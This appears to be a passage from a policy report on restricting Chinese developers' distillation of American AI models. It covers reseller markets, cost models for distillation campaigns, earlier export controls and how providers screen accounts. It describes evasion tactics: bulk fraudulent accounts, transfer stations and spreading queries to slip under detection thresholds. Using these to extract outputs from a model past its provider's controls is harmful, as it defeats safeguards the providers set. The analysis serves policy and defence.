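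The routing service holds the records that would connect a request to a customer, but it has no obligation to share them. It also has little incentive to look for distillation, because its business depends on handling as many requests as possible. OpenRouter lets customers limit their requests to models whose developers permit distillation. This helps companies that want to follow the rules, but a distiller can leave the option off. CNAS bases its concern about routing services more on how they work than on any known campaign that used one.

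The developers of leading models have considerable leverage over routing services, which would have little to sell without those models. OpenAI has begun to use this leverage. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* reports that since 20 November 2026 businesses have needed OpenAI's approval to give other people direct access to its models. Using a model only within an app's own features doesn't by itself require approval. This boundary may be hard to police, because an app can be little more than a chat window. It is also too early to tell whether the rule reduces distillation. But OpenAI can now make cooperation a condition of approval, which would give routing services a commercial reason to report suspicious customers.

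Users can also run open-source routing software on their own machines. Then no outside business holds records, and a regulator can question only the user. The software doesn't hide who the user is, so a barred developer still needs to get an account from somewhere.

### Transfer stations

Barred developers can get accounts, or buy the use of them, from transfer stations. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) describes a supply chain in which most businesses do only one or two jobs. Account merchants register or acquire accounts in bulk, and other firms provide phone numbers and payment services. The transfer station pools the accounts, passes its customers' questions to the provider and takes payment in yuan. Some customers are resellers who repackage the access for individuals on shopping sites such as Taobao. When a provider bans one operator, the account merchants and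 customers remain, and someone else can reconnect them within hours.

A transfer station that passes on questions can read both the questions and the answers, and it knows how the customer pays. One that only sells logins may know almost nothing about how people use them. Neither has any reason to report a distiller, since both are paid to conceal their customers. One large operator, CloseAI, lists the cost of banned accounts among its ordinary business expenses.

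Qian found that customers usually pay one yuan, about 14 US cents, for a dollar's worth of use, and puts the typical discount at 70 to 90%. Operators can charge so little partly because they get access cheaply, for example by splitting one flat-rate subscription among several customers. Some accounts are paid for with stolen credit cards, though nobody knows how many. Operators can save more by secretly substituting a cheaper model, or charge customers for more usage than they needed.

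Transfer stations may also sell their logs, which can include every question and answer that passes through their servers. A record of Claude fixing a real company's software is good training material. Several Chinese developers told Qian that cheap access is just a way to attract customers and that the real profit comes from the logs. If this is true, a developer could distil Claude without sending it a question, and no check on Claude's customers would reveal it. Qian writes in one place that systematic harvesting and sale "remains unverified", but in another that the data "demonstrably" reaches buyers who use it for purposes such as training models. The cautious version fits her evidence better, because the collections of Claude's reasoning she points to circulate publicly with no clear origin and could have come from a transfer station or from anyone else with an account.

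The evidence on the market's size is patchy. CNAS found that the top reseller of Claude access on Chinese shopping sites had made more than 50,000 sales. That is a large public trade, but a sale could be a small top-up or a month's heavy use, so the figure doesn't measure how many questions reached Claude. CNAS also scanned the internet for two programs that transfer stations commonly run on, and found unusually many copies in Hong Kong and Singapore. Blocking traffic from those cities would also cut off the many lawful subsidiaries there. Singapore led the world in Claude use per person in April 2026, and Qian hints that hidden Chinese use is the reason. It probably explains some of the lead, but a small city full of technology companies would rank high anyway.

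The House Select Committee on China found that major transfer station operators, including CloseAI and BianXie AI, send their traffic over networks run by the state-owned carriers China Telecom and China Unicom. American regulators revoked both carriers' permission to operate in the United States in 2021 and 2022. CNAS concludes that users' questions and answers reach companies that must cooperate with China's security services. But a carrier can't normally read encrypted traffic, so a leak is more likely to come from the transfer station, which can read everything it passes on and is subject to the same Chinese laws if it operates in China.

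The best evidence that distillers use this market comes from Anthropic, which reported in February that Chinese developers had bought access from commercial resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of other customers. If those accounts were among the roughly 24,000 behind the February campaigns, that reseller supplied most of them. CloseAI's claim that Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent are clients is weaker evidence, because it is advertising and a company may be a client only because some of its programmers want a better coding assistant.

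Ordinary users appear to sustain most of this market. Qian lists professors, students, programmers and hobbyists among the customers. *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* describes transfer stations as serving start-ups and other professionals who want steadier access than a single purchased account provides. Most of these people want help with their work and would keep buying even if every large developer stopped distilling. Their questions also make a distiller's traffic harder to pick out.

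China's government could do more to close the market, since its rules forbid AI services that haven't registered and passed a security assessment. Qian reports that most small operators escape punishment, though larger businesses face more risk, and that Beijing isn't especially motivated to keep its developers away from American models.

### What unofficial sellers actually supply

A buyer can't easily tell which model is answering. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether unofficial sellers deliver what they advertise. The researchers began with papers from two 2024 AI conferences that had published code. Of 92 projects that used a language model through an API, 21 had used at least one unofficial seller. A wider search for code that used the same sellers eventually turned up 17 sellers and 187 research papers. Individuals who gave no verifiable identity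 ran 15 of the 17 businesses, and four had closed by the time the paper was written.

The researchers then audited three popular sellers between September and December 2025. They bought access to the same eight models from each seller, making 24 cases, and compared the answers with those from the official APIs. They also used a fingerprinting tool, which sends a model a set of chosen questions and finds the known model with the most similar replies. In 11 of the 24 cases (45.83%), the tool identified a different model from the one advertised. In three more, it identified the advertised model, but the replies were unusually different from the official ones. When the researchers tested the tool on services they had set up themselves, it was right 96% of the time.

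The tool found the wrong model in five of eight cases at one seller, four at another and two at the third. On mathematics and science questions, the best seller's models scored on average 2.64 percentage points below the official ones, while the worst seller's scored 9.81 points below. That seller's version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 40 points below the official one on the AIME mathematics contest. Paying more didn't seem to help, though three sellers are too few to settle whether price matters.

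A mismatch doesn't always mean the customer got a worse model. In four of the 11 cases, the tool identified a larger or newer model from the same company, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. Some of the identifications are also doubtful. What two sellers offered as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, but scored only about 2 to 8 points below the real GPT-5 on AIME. Such a small model is unlikely to score that high, so the tool may have picked the closest match in its database rather than the model that was actually answering.

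A model that passes the fingerprint test but performs poorly may be a worse problem for a distiller. All three sellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the test, but they answered only about 37% of a set of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 83.82% for the official version. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the sellers were using the real model with its reasoning reduced or switched off to save money. A distiller who bought those answers would have much poorer training data, even if it came from the right model.

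A large developer can probably protect itself against sellers who substitute another model. It can test a seller with questions whose answers it knows, keep testing during the campaign and switch sellers if the quality drops. The audit may not show what such a developer would receive, because it left out Claude, the main target of the campaigns on record, and sellers may treat a large regular buyer better than a researcher who spends a few dollars. Substitution doesn't inflate Anthropic's counts, because Anthropic counts only exchanges that reached Claude. Small teams are among the most likely to train on the wrong model's answers, as are buyers of second-hand logs, who can't go back and question the model that wrote them.

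## Must a restriction short of a full ban fail?

Barred developers have so many ways to buy access that any restriction short of a full ban can look pointless. The argument for that conclusion has five steps:

1. Distillation needs only a model's outputs.
2. Any channel that stays open supplies outputs.
3. Buyers can move to whichever channel stays open.
4. So only a full ban stops distillation.
5. A full ban also shuts out every legitimate user.

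Lambert comes close to this view in Interconnects, writing that fully restricting distillation "seems almost impossible" while access is so widely distributed. He says a developer that considers distillation an extreme risk can offer its model only inside its own products, but he doubts that any leading developer will withdraw its API soon.

The argument is mostly right that answers leak easily. But a full ban wouldn't stop distillation either, and a restriction can be worth having even if some distillation continues.

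### What a distiller needs besides answers

A distiller needs no special access to the model it copies. Someone with thousands of coordinated accounts may learn more about a model than one customer could, but LawAI points out that each answer is the kind any customer can get. Apart from hidden reasoning, a provider has no type of output that it could withhold from distillers and still sell to everyone else.

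Answers alone don't produce a strong model, though. The distiller also needs good questions, a student model worth training and the chips to train it. Lambert describes fine-tuning on a teacher's answers as the start of a long process. The distiller then has to generate and filter more data and train the student with extensive reinforcement learning before it performs anything like GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3. A government that can't cut off the answers may still be able to restrict something else the distiller needs, most obviously chips.

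Open channels also differ in how much they supply. A chat subscription has usage limits, an unofficial seller may pass off a weaker model as the real one, and a subsidiary that buys openly from OpenAI can lose its account, as Alibaba-affiliated users did in June. Any of these channels will supply one answer, but these problems make it much harder to collect 28.8 million good ones.

### Whether buyers can simply move

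When a provider closes one route, distillers seem to find another. According to CNAS, transfer stations replace blocked servers faster than anyone can update the blacklists. Removing one copy of self-hosted routing software also achieves little, because anyone can set up another from the same public code.

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restriction without a supervised alternative pushes demand to where nobody can monitor it. Gomes is writing mainly about open-weight models, and cites a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or had evidence that employees were using banned public AI tools. A stricter rule could have the same effect on distillation. If OpenAI stopped selling to Chinese-owned companies in Singapore, some would buy from a transfer station instead, and OpenAI would no longer know who they were.

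But a distiller who moves to another channel still depends on the provider, which can close the new account too. Every question for Claude ends up on a server that Anthropic or one of a few cloud companies runs. CNAS points out that a transfer station can hide who is asking but not the question itself, which still has to reach the model. Distillers can nearly always move again, but each move takes effort or money, and they have to move more often if the provider recognises them quickly.

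### What a full ban would leave in place

If the Commerce Department reissued its June order and never lifted it, distillers would still have every answer they had already saved, and could train several generations of student models on them. They could also keep querying other models, since the order covered only two of Anthropic's. American security agencies accuse DeepSeek of distilling Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok. If they are right, DeepSeek wouldn't need to start from scratch with a new provider.

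Other models aren't always good substitutes. In February, Lambert wrote in Interconnects that no other model quite matched Claude Opus 4.6 at agentic work, which made it an unusually valuable teacher model for that skill. He expected the advantage to shrink over the next few months, as it had in mathematics, where distillers now have plenty of teacher models.

Older models are better substitutes for the newest ones as teachers than one might expect. According to Lambert, the OpenThoughts and Olmo teams have struggled to switch to the strongest models as teachers, and a smaller, unexpected choice often works best. He also thinks Fable 5 probably came out too late to have taught Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2, which contradicts a White House official's accusation in July that Moonshot distilled Fable to build K3. Lambert is reasoning from the timeline, and the official may have had evidence that isn't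 public. If Lambert is right, a full ban on Fable from its first day would not have affected K3.

Chinese open-weight models can also serve as teachers, and they already have whatever skills their developers distilled. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* says that the American developer Thinking Machines used synthetic data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its Inkling model. Kimi is presumably good enough for Moonshot's Chinese competitors too. The supply of open Chinese models may shrink. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) says that Chinese developers seem to be starting to keep their best models proprietary, and Woodward and Rogoyski warn that Beijing could restrict future models. Neither change would affect weights that people have already downloaded.

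Even a permanent full ban wouldn't end distillation. To come close, it would have to cover the leading models of every American provider, and distillers could still use Chinese models and the answers they had already saved. A ban could, however, deny them a new ability that no earlier model has. Epoch AI notes that leading companies could keep their most powerful models for themselves or for selected customers, which would make it hard for rivals with less computing power to keep up through distillation.

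This is the strongest argument for a very tight control, but it doesn't require a full ban. Releasing a model only to selected customers, as with Mythos 5, would give much of the same protection. The control also has to start before the model goes on general sale. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when the June order arrived. At the average rate of the Alibaba-linked accounts, a distiller could have collected almost two million answers in that time.

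The last step of the argument is true by definition, because a full ban shuts out everyone. In *2028*, Anthropic asks Washington both to restrict Chinese developers' access to American models and to promote American AI around the world. A partial restriction can serve both aims, but a full ban would work against the second by preventing the export of American models.

### What it would take to price distillers out

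Even if buyers can always find another channel and some distillation continues, a restriction may still make it slower, more expensive or less useful. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* recommends judging export controls in general by whether they slow China's progress, not whether they stop it. A delay has some value to anyone who worries, as Just Security does, about extracted abilities reaching China's military and intelligence services. IAPS argues that distillation is currently far too cheap. The accused companies presumably knew they were breaking the providers' terms and went ahead because the expected cost was trivial compared with the gain.

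A simple formula gives a rough idea of the cost of a campaign:

C = N × p × (1 + m) + (N ÷ q) × a

Here N is the number of exchanges the distiller wants, p is the list price of each, and m is the reseller's mark-up, which is negative for a discount. An account yields q exchanges before the provider closes it, and replacing it costs a. The first half of the formula gives the total spent on answers, and the second half gives the total spent on accounts.

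For N, take the 28.8 million exchanges in Anthropic's June letter about Alibaba. Dividing them among 25,000 accounts makes q = 1,152. This may be too low, since some accounts probably stayed open until Anthropic found the whole campaign. The other values are assumptions:

- **p = $0.25.** This is the price of 10,000 tokens, the bottom of Lambert's range, at the $25 per million output tokens that Daily AI Bites (2026), a small news site, gives for Claude. The real price of an exchange of this size is probably lower, because part of it is the customer's own text, which providers charge less for.
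- **m = −0.8.** This is the middle of the 70 to 90% discounts that Qian found at transfer stations.
- **a = $20.** This is a guess, and the table below also tries $1,000.

With these values, the answers cost $1.44 million and the accounts $0.5 million, for a total of $1.94 million, which Alibaba could easily afford.

The table shows what happens when the provider closes accounts sooner or makes them harder to replace. The last column is for a smaller campaign of 1.2 million exchanges, the number of prompts in Guha and colleagues' open dataset, OpenThoughts 3. RLHF Book's *Lecture 7* gives the dataset's size as about 10 billion tokens.

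| Exchanges per account (q) | Cost of replacing an account (a) | Cost of 28.8 million exchanges | Cost of 1.2 million exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,152 | $20 | $1.9 million | $81,000 |
| 1,152 | $1,000 | $26 million | $1.1 million |
| 100 | $20 | $7.2 million | $300,000 |
| 100 | $1,000 | $289 million | $12 million |
| 10 | $20 | $59 million | $2.5 million |
| 10 | $1,000 | $2.9 billion | $120 million |

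Whether distillation is worthwhile also depends on the cost of making the data without a teacher. Beren calls distilling "vastly cheaper" than employing people but gives no figures. Suppose a million answers written by specialists would be as useful as the data from either campaign, and each answer costs $100. The distiller could then replace the teacher for $100 million.

On that assumption, the large campaign costs more than independent production in only two of the six rows. For it to cost more when replacing an account costs $20, the provider would have to close each account after fewer than six exchanges. If accounts still last for 1,152 exchanges, replacing one would have to cost over $3,900. The small campaign costs more than independent production only in the harshest row. A distiller who faces rising costs can therefore ask fewer and better questions, and will probably still spend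 less than independent production would cost.

The result depends heavily on the price of the alternative. If specialists charged $10 an answer, the large campaign would no longer save money once accounts lasted fewer than about 67 exchanges, or once replacing an account cost more than about $340.

In mathematics and much of coding, the alternative may be cheaper still. A developer can have its own model attempt each problem many times, use a program to pick out the correct attempts, and train on those. Beren says this works, though it wastes some computing. Suppose each attempt takes 10,000 tokens, a million tokens cost $3.48 (the price Daily AI Bites gives for DeepSeek V4), and one attempt in 16 succeeds. A correct answer then costs about 56 cents, and a million of them about $560,000. Fairly modest enforcement could make even the small campaign more expensive than that. So restrictions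 most easily make distillation the more expensive option in fields like these, where a rival would lose little by switching.

Pressure on resellers would have a limited effect. Feldman (2026), in *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence*, argues that Washington has the tools to go after them. Even if enforcement drove resellers' prices to twice the list price, the answers in the large campaign would cost $14.4 million, still far below $100 million. Resellers' discounted prices already cover some of the cost of lost accounts, because resellers such as CloseAI budget for bans. The formula therefore counts part of the current cost of accounts twice, though this matters less as enforcement tightens.

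Stricter identity checks would raise the cost of replacing an account, but a provider may also let verified customers ask many more questions. If each account cost $1,000 and lasted for 100,000 exchanges, the large campaign would need only 288 accounts, at a total cost of $288,000, which is less than the $500,000 in the first example. Stricter checks may therefore make distillation cheaper unless the provider keeps monitoring customers after they pass.

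The formula leaves out delays, bad answers and punishment. Punishment could matter most for a company with a lot to lose. A 10% chance of losing $1 billion to sanctions adds $100 million to the expected cost, no matter how many accounts the distiller can buy.

ByteDance shows that a large developer can do without distillation. *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company's founder, Zhang Yiming, barred its researchers from distilling rival models that year and accepted slower progress. Smaller developers would find this harder because they lack a platform like TikTok to supply data. *Interconnected*, written after visits to most of China's leading AI developers, reports that one team tried Chinese data suppliers and gave up because the quality was poor. For such a team, $100 million might not buy a good substitute for distillation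 at first.

Interconnected also suggests that letting some distillation continue might serve American interests, because a student model can't surpass its teacher. That premise is too strong, since Claude Sonnet was for a time better than the larger model that helped train it. But a developer that can get good answers cheaply has less reason to build its own supply, and a successful restriction would increase its incentive to do so.

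### Earlier controls that leaked

Governments have tried partial controls on many technologies that are easy to move or copy. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their controls through a committee called CoCom. The American Action Forum concludes that these controls delayed rival countries' technological development but didn't prevent those countries from acquiring the technology.

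Spyware is a less encouraging case. In 2013 dozens of countries added it to the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement on exports of arms and of civilian technology with military uses. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) calls this the closest precedent for multilateral export controls on a category of software. According to the Atlantic Council, some countries never joined and others enforced the rules loosely, so vendors moved to where the rules were weakest. When a spyware firm came under scrutiny, its founders and staff often reappeared at a new one.

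Transfer stations can do the same, so the Atlantic Council's advice to track people as well as companies applies to them too. The comparison with spyware vendors doesn't hold for the companies that make the models, because Anthropic, Google and OpenAI can't leave American jurisdiction for a friendlier country as easily as a spyware vendor can.

Companies and smugglers have evaded chip controls on a huge scale. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) reports that a shell company working with Huawei illegally obtained over 2 million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC until 2024. That is ten times as many AI chips as the American commerce secretary expected Huawei to produce in 2025. Anthropic cites charges against a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others for diverting $2.5 billion in servers to China. Gomes describes another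 network that smuggled at least $160 million in Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025.

The controls still had some effect. AI Frontiers judged in mid-2025 that restrictions on chipmaking machines had severely held back Chinese chip production, while restrictions on the chips themselves had not seriously slowed the improvement of Chinese models. The chip restrictions may have made it harder to serve those models to customers. DeepSeek had to limit access to its API after releasing R1, presumably because it was short of chips. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem."

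Graylin and Rosenwasser read the same history more pessimistically. They point out that the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed during three years of tightening chip controls, and suggest that the controls sped this up by forcing China to build a cheaper and more self-sufficient industry. Liang's complaint suggests that the controls at least hurt in the short run. Whether China would be further along without them is much harder to know.

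Once a chip leaves the seller, the seller can't see who uses it. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), chip controls assume that somebody can check on users after the sale, detect shipments through third countries, and stop barred companies from renting equivalent computing. The controls themselves provide none of these abilities. A model provider is in a better position, because it handles every question and can close an account at any time. But a distiller can copy a saved answer as often as it likes, whereas a smuggled chip can do only a limited amount of work.

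Renting computing abroad is more like distillation, because the customer never possesses the product. The Financial Times found that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their main models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. Anthropic says this was legal because the law covered chip sales but not remote access. The November chip rule closes part of this gap by restricting which customers a foreign data centre may serve, but enforcing it means monitoring data centre operators in several countries. Controls on American models would be easier to enforce in this respect, because most of the companies that run them are American.

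Encryption controls are the best-known failure. In the 1990s the American government restricted exports of strong encryption software, so companies sold a strong version at home and a weaker one abroad. But foreign programmers could write strong encryption themselves, and copies of American programs spread over the internet. The government also promoted key escrow, in which an authorised body would hold spare keys so that police could read encrypted messages. That policy failed too, and Jarvis and Martin examine why in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*. In 2000 the government dropped most of the export limits. The lesson applies to open-weight models and saved answers, because a government cannot switch off a copy that is already abroad. It applies much less to a model like Claude, whose weights stay on the provider's servers.

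Trade sanctions usually leak through third countries. After 2022, sanctioned Western goods reached Russia through Armenia and Kyrgyzstan, among others. Buyers normally pay more for goods that take such a detour. Customers of transfer stations, however, pay far less than the official price for model access, which suggests that the restrictions are weak. The discount has other causes, including shared subscriptions and stolen credit cards, but a restriction that seriously hindered buyers should have pushed the price up.

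### Whether chip controls make up for the leaks

Supporters of access controls reply that these don't have to work alone since, as Anthropic argues, a distiller also needs a minimum amount of computing. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues more broadly that rivals will get around any single control, but would find it much harder to evade limits on computing, limits on queries and checks on cloud customers all at once.

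The minimum computing power that Anthropic describes is probably low for the imitation training itself. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token. DeepSeek-R1 uses 37 billion parameters at a time, so training a model of that size on 28.8 million exchanges of 10,000 tokens each would take about 6.4 × 10²² operations. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so training on the whole campaign's output would add less than 2%. A chip control strict enough to prevent this would have to prevent almost all training of large models in China.

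Chips matter much more for pre-training the student and for its later reinforcement learning. CNAS adds that the developer needs chips to serve the finished model to customers.

Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold gap in computing power but doesn't close it. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. If the gap widens that way, distillation will make up for less and less of it.

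Chip controls also make distillation more attractive. Lambert writes in Interconnects that some developers have more money than they can spend on scarce chips, and using someone else's model is one of the few other ways to get more computing. Getting into a banned API is also much easier than smuggling and setting up tens of thousands of chips. The Reuters review in AsiaOne describes using American models' output as part of China's effort to offset the chip restrictions.

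Controls on model access and controls on chips support each other. If access to models stays easy, developers can use American data centres to do work that their own chips can't handle. A developer that loses access to Claude but has plenty of chips can generate much of its training data itself, for example by having its own model attempt problems until it gets them right. IAPS therefore wants the Commerce Department to consider the risk of distillation when it decides on chip exports and remote access to chips abroad.

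Adding controls doesn't always add protection. One purchase from a transfer station can get a distiller past an identity check, a block on Chinese internet addresses and a limit on each account. But buying Claude access doesn't provide chips for training, so a developer short of both has two separate problems to solve. Chatham House warns that even a combination of controls will leave gaps between countries if each government acts alone.

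Lambert thinks restricting chip sales would have far more impact than restricting distillation, so he would choose chips if Washington could tighten only one. His view is consistent with a forecast from Moonshot, which expects the usual six months between its major releases to stretch to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Anthropic accuses Moonshot of distilling Claude on a large scale, so access to a strong teacher model evidently doesn't remove the company's need for chips.

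## Can providers tell a distiller from an ordinary customer?

A restriction that leaves some customers with access works only as well as the provider can tell distillers from the rest. Providers do catch distillers. Anthropic, for example, traced some accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek, but only after those accounts had collected their answers. To prevent that, the provider has to recognise a distiller much earlier, perhaps after only a few questions.

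### Four kinds of sign

CNAS sorts the signs of distillation into four kinds: what a customer asks, who the customer appears to be, where the traffic comes from, and how the customer behaves over time.

The content of a distiller's questions is the hardest sign to hide, but it is hard to interpret because every distillation method the Frontier Model Forum lists resembles a legitimate use. A distiller may give the teacher model a chain of reasoning and ask for criticism, as a student might with a draft proof. It may ask for labels for thousands of images, as a museum might when digitising its collection. It may ask the model to explain in detail how it grades an essay, as an exam board might.

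Providers can't identify a distiller from the content of queries when the developer buys records of other people's conversations, because those people asked their questions wanting the answers. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this route more elusive than direct querying, which may be simple enough to stop.

Identity covers the customer's name, email address, payment method and account history. It is most useful for linking accounts. DeepSeek's accounts, for example, shared payment methods. Anthropic found that distillers most often set up false accounts through its programmes for education, security research and start-ups, so it tightened the checks on all three. But a purchased account can have an ordinary name and history, and a transfer station's customers don't appear in the provider's records.

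Providers can check a customer's IP address, whether it belongs to an office or a home, and whether it matches the country on the account. But resellers can route traffic through the same data centres that ordinary companies use, and many honest customers travel or connect through an employer's network abroad. IP addresses are therefore more useful for linking accounts that already look suspicious than for blocking unknown customers.

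Providers can look at how an account behaves over time, including its volume of requests, its use of repeated templates and any sudden move to a newly released model. The September 2026 advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI also lists as warning signs new accounts that immediately run at their maximum and subscriptions used far more than their price would suggest. A start-up whose app has just become popular might show most of these signs too.

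The signs of distillation are much stronger together. A new account, a narrow set of questions and constant use are each unremarkable, but few honest customers combine all three and also share a payment card with dozens of other accounts. Anthropic identified Moonshot from request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff. It identified MiniMax partly by comparing the timing of the traffic with the company's public product plans. Such comparisons require a lot of traffic. Anthropic caught MiniMax before it released the model it was training, which is early for these cases, and still counted over 13 million exchanges.

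Attributions can also contain factual errors. NSA, CISA and FBI say that DeepSeek distilled models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI and Anthropic released those two models after mid-2025, and DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. The error may just be carelessness, and it doesn't show that the accusation is false. Still, a company that lost access or faced sanctions on such evidence would have good reason to want to see it.

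### How screening errors add up

Distillers are rare, so even an accurate check can flag mostly honest customers. Suppose a provider has 100 million accounts, and distillers control 25,000 of them, about the number Anthropic linked to Alibaba. If a check catches 95% of the distillers' accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, it flags 23,750 distillers' accounts and about 100,000 honest ones, so more than four out of five flags are wrong.

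The provider can do better by checking fewer people. The table keeps the same error rates and changes only who gets checked. All the figures are assumptions.

| Accounts checked | Distillers among them | Distillers flagged | Honest accounts flagged | Flags that are correct | Distillers missed, including those not checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 million | 25,000 | 23,750 | 99,975 | 19% | 1,250 |
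| 1 million heavy users | 20,000 | 19,000 | 980 | 95% | 6,000 |
| 1 million heavy users, after most distillers cut their use per account | 2,500 | 2,375 | 998 | 70% | 22,625 |
| 2 million users of one powerful model | 12,500 | 11,875 | 1,988 | 86% | 13,125 |

Checking only heavy users nearly eliminates the false alarms if the distillers are heavy users, but they may not be. The Alibaba-linked accounts averaged 26 exchanges a day, which no sensible threshold would count as heavy. If distillers spread their questions over more accounts, the check misses most of them.

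The error rate probably wouldn't stay the same either. A company that runs an automated coding tool all night looks more like a distiller than someone who asks for a recipe does. If the check wrongly flagged 2% of honest heavy users, it would flag 19,600 of them in the second row of the table, slightly more than the 19,000 distillers it would catch.

The last row assumes that half the distillers use the provider's most powerful model, since MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day. This check leaves older models unprotected, but it protects the model a rival most wants, and only 2 million accounts have to go through it instead of 100 million. It makes sense as a way to keep a new ability from spreading, but much less so if distillers can get what they need from last year's model.

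Even a small number of missed accounts can collect a large dataset. In the first row, the 1,250 remaining distillers could collect 800,000 answers, the size of DeepSeek-R1's fine-tuning set, in about 25 days at 26 exchanges a day each. The provider could repeat the check every month, but if its mistakes fell on different people each time, it would wrongly flag almost 1.2 million honest accounts at least once in a year. Repeated checks would also tend to miss the same distillers, because an account that looks ordinary in January will probably look ordinary in February.

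What the provider does after flagging an account therefore matters as much as the error rate. Closing 100,000 honest accounts would do serious harm, while asking their owners for identification would be a smaller nuisance. Suppose the identity check stops 80% of the flagged distillers and wrongly rejects 1% of the flagged honest customers. About 19,000 distillers and 1,000 honest customers would lose access. The other 99,000 honest customers would have handed over their documents unnecessarily, and 6,000 distillers would still have accounts.

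### Identity and nationality checks

Anthropic already runs a second check of roughly this kind. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification*, individuals need a government photo ID and a phone, because the company may ask for a live selfie. Someone verifying an organisation must give its legal name and other identifying details. Persona, an outside company, handles the process. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* reports that Persona's system turns the selfie into a template of the person's face and compares it with the ID. The system doesn't accept photocopies or screenshots.

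An identity check makes it harder to open thousands of accounts under invented names. It shows that a real person had a real document at the time, but not who will use the account later or where the model's answers will go. Someone who sells accounts could pay people to verify them and hand over the logins.

Identity checks burden every honest customer who is asked to complete one. Some people use a chatbot for questions about their health or politics and don't want their passport linked to the account. Anthropic promises to use the data only to confirm identity, but a customer whose data leaks can't change their face as they would a password. Discord, a chat service, chose Persona for its age checks in February 2026 but backed out after users objected. Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback* describes a similar reaction among Claude's users.

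To enforce a foreign-person ban like the June order, a provider would have to collect proof of immigration status as well as identity. A permanent resident of the United States can legally use the model even with a Chinese passport, so a provider that checked only passports would turn away people the law allows.

Distillers are even harder to identify among business customers, because the provider usually sees the company's credentials and not the employee who asked the question. The company would have to check its own users. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised customers to find every system that could call the restricted models, including sales platforms, coding tools and autonomous agents, and to work out which foreign employees and contractors could reach them. Some of these systems switch automatically to the newest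 model, so a company could give a foreign employee access to a controlled model without anyone deciding to.

Nationality is also a poor guide to who is distilling. A Chinese doctoral student in Boston would lose a tool that her classmates use, while an American who rents out logins would keep access. Employers might keep foreign staff off important projects or avoid hiring them. American law generally forbids employers to discriminate by national origin but makes exceptions where another law requires different treatment, so a company would have to work out how much exclusion the order required.

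Nationality checks seem to do too little against distillation to justify the burden. Deemed-export rules already require companies to distinguish people by nationality, and makers of sensitive equipment manage to do so, but they control access for a limited number of engineers. Anthropic said Fable 5 was available to hundreds of millions of people. The distillers in the recorded campaigns also used fraudulent accounts, so many would presumably have lied about their nationality too.

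### Ownership tests and checks by resellers

Under an ownership test, a provider screens companies by who controls them, regardless of their staff's nationality. Anthropic's September 2025 rule was the first public move by a major American AI company to block customers on this basis, according to TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025). Ownership is a better test than nationality when screening for distillation, because training a leading model takes a large organisation and the accused developers are all companies.

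The ownership test is simple for a wholly owned subsidiary but can be difficult for anything else. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60% of a Singapore holding company, which owns 60% of a software firm. The Chinese company's indirect stake in the software firm is only 36% (60% of 60%), but it controls the firm through a majority at each step. Anthropic bars organisations whose ownership subjects them to control from an unsupported region, including through majority ownership, so its rule would presumably cover this firm. The provider still has to discover the chain of ownership, and the Atlantic Council found in the spyware industry that cross-border investment makes the real owners hard to trace.

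Even a perfect ownership test would miss purchases through an independent reseller and personal subscriptions that employees buy. It would also block Chinese-owned businesses that have no interest in training models, and the provider would lose those sales.

Providers could require resellers to make these checks on their own customers. The Atlantic Council wants all AI resellers and enterprise customers in the chain to be required to know their business partners and disclose who owns them. IAPS proposes that the standards institute NIST write minimum defences covering access, monitoring, prevention and response. IAPS expects smaller providers, cloud platforms and routing services to benefit most, because they lack the expertise to design their own.

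This should work reasonably well for a routing service, which needs the developers' continued permission to sell their models. It would do little about transfer stations, whose customers pay for concealment. A rule that relies on resellers' honesty is better at distinguishing honest resellers from dishonest ones than at identifying distillers. That is still useful if the provider refuses to serve resellers that won't cooperate.

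The burden would be heaviest for small businesses. A large cloud company can afford a compliance department, but a five-person start-up that builds a tutoring app on Claude can't easily investigate the owners of every school that signs up. Some checks, however, can be done without knowing the customer's name. A reseller could attach a fixed code to each customer's requests, so the developer could see that 50,000 questions came from one customer without learning who it was. The developer could then ask the reseller to investigate only that customer.

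### Release only to approved partners

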